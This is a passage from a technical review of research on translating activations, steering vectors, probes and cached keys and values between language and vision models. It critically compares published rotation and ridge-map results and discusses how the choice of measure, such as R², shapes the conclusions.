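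Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test in response to Smith and colleagues. They start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activation in the source network as a real photograph does. They fit the stitch on these artificial images, using the target network's responses to them, and test it on real photographs. If the target's response depends on details that don't affect the source's activation, it will differ between the artificial image and the photograph, and the stitch will work poorly.

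With this test, networks that rely on different cues no longer looked alike. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes) also looked less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. Athanasiadis and colleagues also criticise direct matching because it counts activation errors that have no effect on the target's later layers. Their alternative compares activations at the stitched layer and at the layers after it, up to the last one before the output. The map then has no closed-form solution, because the later layers are nonlinear.

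## How accurate the maps are between language models

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well rotations work between language models. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found that a rotation predicts a model's activations worse than a constant would. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) found that a rotation steers a model 92% as well as a ridge map does. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies fitted and scored their rotations.

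Armstrong and colleagues paired each of five "teacher" models (7 to 70 billion parameters) with each of four smaller "student" models, giving 20 pairs. Their inputs were the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They took the activation vector at each question's last token and scaled it to length one. They describe fitting the maps from teacher to student on 70% of the questions and testing them on the rest. The table gives the average R² at three-quarters of each model's depth.

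| Map | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Rotation | −0.557 | −1.290 |
| Ridge fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.274 | −0.218 |

They conclude that an affine map relates the models' spaces but a rotation does not.

Murphy and Brostow translated steering vectors, each of which makes one word more likely. They fitted maps on 6,000 words for 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, then tested them on 300 other words. Their main score, described in the section on solving for the map, compares the side effects of a translated vector with those of the receiving model's own vector. The rotation scored nearly as well as ridge regression, and rescaling by each model's covariance removed most of the difference.

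On a simpler score, the share of tests in which the intended word ranked first among 2,500 candidates, the rotation beat ridge at mid-depth by 95.5% to 91.7%. The model's own vector scored 98.2%. Which map does better can also depend on steering strength. In a vision–language model, ridge led by 85% to 72% at one strength, but at 1.6 times that strength the rotation reached 87% and ridge got worse.

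### How much the measure explains

R² falls when a translated vector has the wrong length. Murphy and Brostow's score doesn't, because they give every steering vector a standard length. As shown in the section on solving for the map, a plain rotation between centred spaces of equal variance has an R² of 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the alignment, and the best scale factor raises it to ρ². The choice of measure can therefore change whether a map appears to work when alignment is weak, but it matters little when alignment is strong. Leaving out the scale factor lowers R² from 0.16 to −0.20 at ρ = 0.4, but only from 0.59 to 0.54 at ρ = 0.77, the value for late layers on Murphy and Brostow's fitting words.

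If the variances differ, let r² be the total variance of the rotated source divided by that of the target. Then

R² = 2ρr − r²

Armstrong and colleagues mention no centering, intercept or scale factor for their rotation, while their ridge map has an intercept and can shrink its predictions. They attribute the rotation's failure to the missing scaling and bias, which may be right. Adding a shift and a single scale factor to the rotation would have been easy and made the comparison fairer.

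Two models can still have different variances after every vector is scaled to length one, because the vectors' shared component accounts for part of that length. Suppose the activations for different questions have an average cosine similarity of 0.6 in the teacher and 0.8 in the student. The total variances are then about 0.4 and 0.2, so r² is 2 if the rotation keeps all of the teacher's variance. The table shows the alignment the published scores would imply for different values of r², assuming the means match.

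| r² | ρ implied by −0.557 (TruthfulQA) | R² with the best scale | ρ implied by −1.290 (GSM8K) | R² with the best scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 | −0.15 | none above 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The GSM8K score is more informative because it is below −1. With matching means and equal variances, R² would fall below −1 only if the alignment were negative, which is unlikely for a fitted rotation. So the means or the variances probably differed, and a shift or a scale factor would have raised the score.

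This reasoning assumes that R² pools all the target's features. The study doesn't report whether its R² does, and scikit-learn, which it used for ridge regression, averages the features' separate R² values by default. Averaging can make a rotation look much worse than pooling does. In the three-feature example from the section on extreme coordinates, the unscaled rotation has a pooled R² of 0.61 but an average R² of −0.03.

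Armstrong and colleagues note that the rotation did worse than ridge fitted on shuffled pairs, but this comparison is also uneven because ridge can shrink useless predictions and a rotation can't. With equal variances, a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs would score about −1 on new questions, so the rotation's score of −0.557 may be well above chance.

### Too few anchors for a rotation

The number of anchors probably matters as much as the measure. The comparison of maps in the first table probably used only 200 questions for fitting and 100 for testing, because its ridge averages match, to three decimals, those from another test in the same paper that used this split. Even 70% of TruthfulQA is only about 570 questions, while the students' activation spaces have 1,536 to 3,072 dimensions, so the anchors leave most of the rotation undetermined.

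A rotation can have a much lower R² than a linear map that uses the same matched directions, because a rotation cannot shrink its predictions. Suppose the source and target have equal variance, and half of it lies in directions that the rotation matches with an alignment of 0.8. The rotation pairs the remaining directions arbitrarily, with an alignment of zero. Its R² is 0.6 on the matched half and −1 on the rest, or −0.2 overall. A linear map that shrinks the matched directions by the right amount and ignores the others has an R² of 0.32. The difference of 0.52 is more than half the gap of 0.90 that the study found on TruthfulQA.

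Murphy and Brostow avoided this problem by using 6,000 words, more than the number of dimensions in any model in the comparison, and a rotation that discards directions the anchors don't match.

The kind of vector being mapped seems to matter less. When Murphy and Brostow mapped ordinary activations instead of word directions, the rotation scored 0.81 and ridge regression 0.89, so the rotation still kept 91% of ridge's score. However, they averaged each word's activations over several pieces of text, which removes much of the variation found in activations from single questions.

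The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Rescaling by each model's covariance improved the rotation, so some real stretching between models remains, but Armstrong and colleagues' scores don't show how much. Refitting their rotation with centring, a scale factor and only the matched directions would give a better estimate.

### Trained stitches within a model family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained affine maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. They used a large set of anchors, drawn from 180,000 samples of web text, and minimized the squared error by gradient descent. They trained one map in each direction and added a penalty to make the two maps undo each other.

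The table gives the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better. In a stitched model, one model's early layers feed the other's later layers.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

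The best of the six stitched models, which mapped GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, performed about as well as GPT-2 small alone. The other five performed worse than either of the models they combined. For example, stitching Gemma-2 2B into Gemma-2 9B gave a perplexity of about 27, compared with 12 and 11 for the separate models.

Sending Gemma-2 2B's activations into the 9B model's space and back raised the loss much less, to 2.53, which is almost the same as with no translation. This is only weak evidence of how well the larger model can use the translated vectors, because training directly penalized round-trip errors.

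Chen and colleagues also transferred sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. To use a smaller model's autoencoder on a larger model, one maps the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space, applies the autoencoder, and maps the result back. Since both maps are affine, one can fold them into the autoencoder's weights. After transfer, the share of variance the autoencoder failed to explain rose from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because the transferred directions span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. The transferred autoencoder was still a good starting point for training. On Pythia, it reduced the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance by 30% to 50%, even counting the computation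 spent on the maps.

Features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Steering vectors for languages showed a similar split. Each vector was the average activation on text in one language minus the average on English text. The table shows how often Gemma-2 2B answered English prompts in the intended language, for five of the 20 languages.

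| Language | The 2B model's own vector | Vector translated from the 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 77% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Across all 20 languages, the rate averaged 54% with the model's own vectors and 29% with translated ones. Transfer worked better for languages more common in the web text used to fit the maps, which is consistent with the anchors rarely varying in the directions that distinguish the rarer languages.

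Vectors translated into the 9B model sometimes beat the model's own, by 69% to 9% for French. This comparison is doubtful because the 9B model's own vectors almost entirely failed for nine consecutive languages in the paper's list, which looks more like a fault in the run than a property of those languages.

Transfer was also weaker between chat versions of the Gemma models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the maps handled the chat format's special tokens poorly because those tokens don't occur in ordinary web text.

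### Transfer across subject areas

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether ridge maps still work when the content changes, using the datasets TruthfulQA and GSM8K. They fitted the maps on 200 questions from one dataset and tested them on 100 questions from the other. The maps failed for all 20 model pairs in both directions, with an average R² of −3.83 from TruthfulQA to GSM8K and −1.73 from GSM8K to TruthfulQA.

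They conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces, meaning that activations for the two kinds of question vary in perpendicular directions. But orthogonality alone would give an R² of about zero. A ridge map sends directions absent from its anchors to zero, so its predictions would hardly vary. A constant prediction equal to the correct mean has an R² of exactly zero, and a strongly negative R² requires predictions far from that mean.

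A shifted mean would have this effect. Suppose a map fitted on TruthfulQA returns the student's average TruthfulQA activation for every arithmetic problem. Let D be the distance between the student's average activations on the two datasets, and V the total variance of its activations on GSM8K. Then

R² = −D² / V

This formula doesn't include the teacher, and the published scores do depend almost entirely on the student. The table gives the range over the five teachers.

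| Student | TruthfulQA to GSM8K | GSM8K to TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −8.17 to −7.87 | −3.23 to −2.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −3.06 to −2.51 | −1.31 to −1.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.85 to −2.39 | −1.19 to −1.08 |
| Phi-3-mini | −1.93 to −1.81 | −1.67 to −1.49 |

The formula also explains why the two directions differ. D is the same both ways, but V changes because it is the variance on the test dataset. Arithmetic problems probably resemble each other more than questions about health, law and history do, which would make V smaller and the score more negative on GSM8K.

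A layer sweep of maps from Mistral-7B to Qwen2.5-1.5B also fits this account. In transfer from TruthfulQA to GSM8K, R² was between −11.9 and −11.0 at the student's mid-depth but between −3.3 and −2.9 near its end, and the choice of teacher layer mattered much less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that errors injected at mid-depth have more time to spread through later layers. Such spreading can't affect R², which compares activations at the injection layer, before any later layer runs.

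Even if the means differ between datasets, the anchors may also be missing directions. The shift between datasets is itself a direction along which anchors from one dataset may barely vary, and correcting the mean might raise R² only to zero. One could separate the two effects by keeping the fitted matrix and recomputing only the constant from the average activations on the new dataset. A clearly positive R² would then mean that the datasets share directions that the map translates correctly.

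Some directions still have an effect when translated by a map that was fitted on very different content. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on the activations of 6,000 single words, excluding trait words and their close relatives, then used the rotations to translate seven personality-trait vectors between four chat models. On average, the translated vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, with a 95% interval from 38% to 78%. A trait vector is a difference between two averages, so any error in the map's constant term cancels.

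### Cached keys and values

While a language model processes a prompt, each of its attention heads computes and stores a key vector and a value vector for each token. If a conversation moves to another model, that model normally has to process the whole prompt again. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ridge regression to translate the first model's stored vectors for the second.

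The procedure fits a separate map for the keys and values of each head in the receiving model. Each map takes input from the k source layers that best predict the receiving layer. Models rotate keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, so the procedure removes this rotation before applying the map and adds the receiving model's version afterwards. Fitting used about 128,000 tokens from 500 texts and took 47 to 87 minutes per pair of models on eight GPUs.

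Using several source layers instead of one made the maps much more accurate. From Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B, it raised the share of variance explained from 56% to 79% for the keys and from 32% to 65% for the values. The table shows how much of the receiving model's normal accuracy remained. The middle column adjusts for guessing, so chance performance counts as zero.

| Models | Average over five tests | Average, adjusted for guessing | GSM8K alone |
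|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 87.5% | 80.7% | 68.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 8B | 76.2% | 65.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 72.8% | 62.9% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 14B | 44.2% | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 41.6% | 11.1% | 1.6% |

The multiple-choice tests understate the damage, because guessing alone gets 25% or 50% of the answers right. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning and the answer, only the closest pair kept nearly all of its accuracy. Llama retained 18.2% of its accuracy, so the 70B model solved at most 18.2% of the problems. The 8B model would probably do better on its own.

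Translation was 2.7 to 25 times faster than processing the prompt again, so it could be useful for pairs like the two Qwen3 models. On the difficult Ministral pairs, a small nonlinear network kept up to 37 percentage points more of the accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the network moving the remaining errors into directions that have little effect on attention.

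### Why a better fit may not change behaviour more

R² weights errors by their size, but a decoder responds strongly to some directions and barely to others. Suppose the target has two uncorrelated features with variances of 9 and 1, and the decoder uses only the smaller one. A map that predicts only the larger feature is useless despite its R² of 0.9, while one that predicts only the smaller feature works perfectly with an R² of 0.1.

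Armstrong and colleagues looked for a link between R² and behaviour. They chose questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student didn't, then blended the teacher's translated activation into the student's while the student generated an answer. This corrected 14% to 50% of the TruthfulQA answers, depending on the pair, with an average of 25%. The average on GSM8K was almost the same. The correlation between R² and the correction rate was −0.07.

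The result is weak evidence that fit doesn't matter. Each pair's best R² was between 0.62 and 0.68, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures. If the correlation is over the 20 pairs, its 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.38.

The correction rates are also hard to interpret. Each is the best of 128 combinations of layers and blending strengths, and the study reports no test with random or wrongly paired vectors, so it does not rule out that any disturbance would have changed some answers. On GSM8K, the weakest blend, with 25% translated activation, was best in 99.4% of cases, and blends of 80% or more corrected nothing. If the translation had been accurate, replacing the student's activation completely should have worked better.

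Heo and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12 tests of cached keys and values. R² had a correlation of −0.20 with the accuracy retained on HellaSwag. The cosine similarity between attention outputs computed with the translated cache and with the model's own cache had a correlation of 0.57. This is a sensible measure because it isn't affected by errors in the cache that don't change attention's output. But with only 12 tests, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.69 to 0.42 for R² and −0.01 to 0.86 for cosine similarity, so it isn't clear that cosine similarity is the better predictor. R² may still be useful for comparing maps between the same two models. From Qwen3-14B to 32B, using eight source layers instead of one raised the R² for keys from 0.56 to 0.79, and Heo and colleagues rank the choice of source layers as the most important part of their method.

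The right map depends on whether one is translating a probe or a steering vector. A probe is a vector w that reads a property from an activation x through the dot product w·x. To use a probe from model A in model B, one maps B's activation x into A's space with a matrix M and takes w·Mx, which equals (Mᵀw)·x. Translating the probe therefore requires the transpose of the map from B to A, while translating a steering vector requires the map from A to B. The two give the same vector if the map is a rotation between spaces of equal size, but generally not if the maps are fitted with ridge regression.

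*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares directions ranging from probes that account for how activations vary to the plain difference between two groups' average activations. The best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference than the best directions for probing were. A direction that detects a property well may therefore be a poor choice for steering, even before it is translated to another model.

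Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested whether one model can use a whole activation from another, using a small nonlinear network trained to map a question's activation between them. On 20 new questions, the translated vector was closest to the correct one 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted translated vectors into the receiving model and checked whether its output resembled the original question more than the other 19. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, it did in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the vector came from a different question. With Mistral-7B as the receiver, it never did for either source model.

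The successful trials are also limited evidence because they used only ten questions, each repeated three times. The model usually wrote about something related to the question instead of answering it. For example, after receiving the vector for "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle.

Zhang (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, translated activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M on questions that take several steps of reasoning. A linear map reached a cosine similarity of about 0.97 after normalisation, but the transfer gave a negative result, as the title indicates. The high similarity may partly reflect a component that all the activations share.

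Translating a single concept direction is less demanding, but its benefits can be hard to detect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal that covered all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Translated directions had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the receiving model's own directions and 65.7% for the baseline. This advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).
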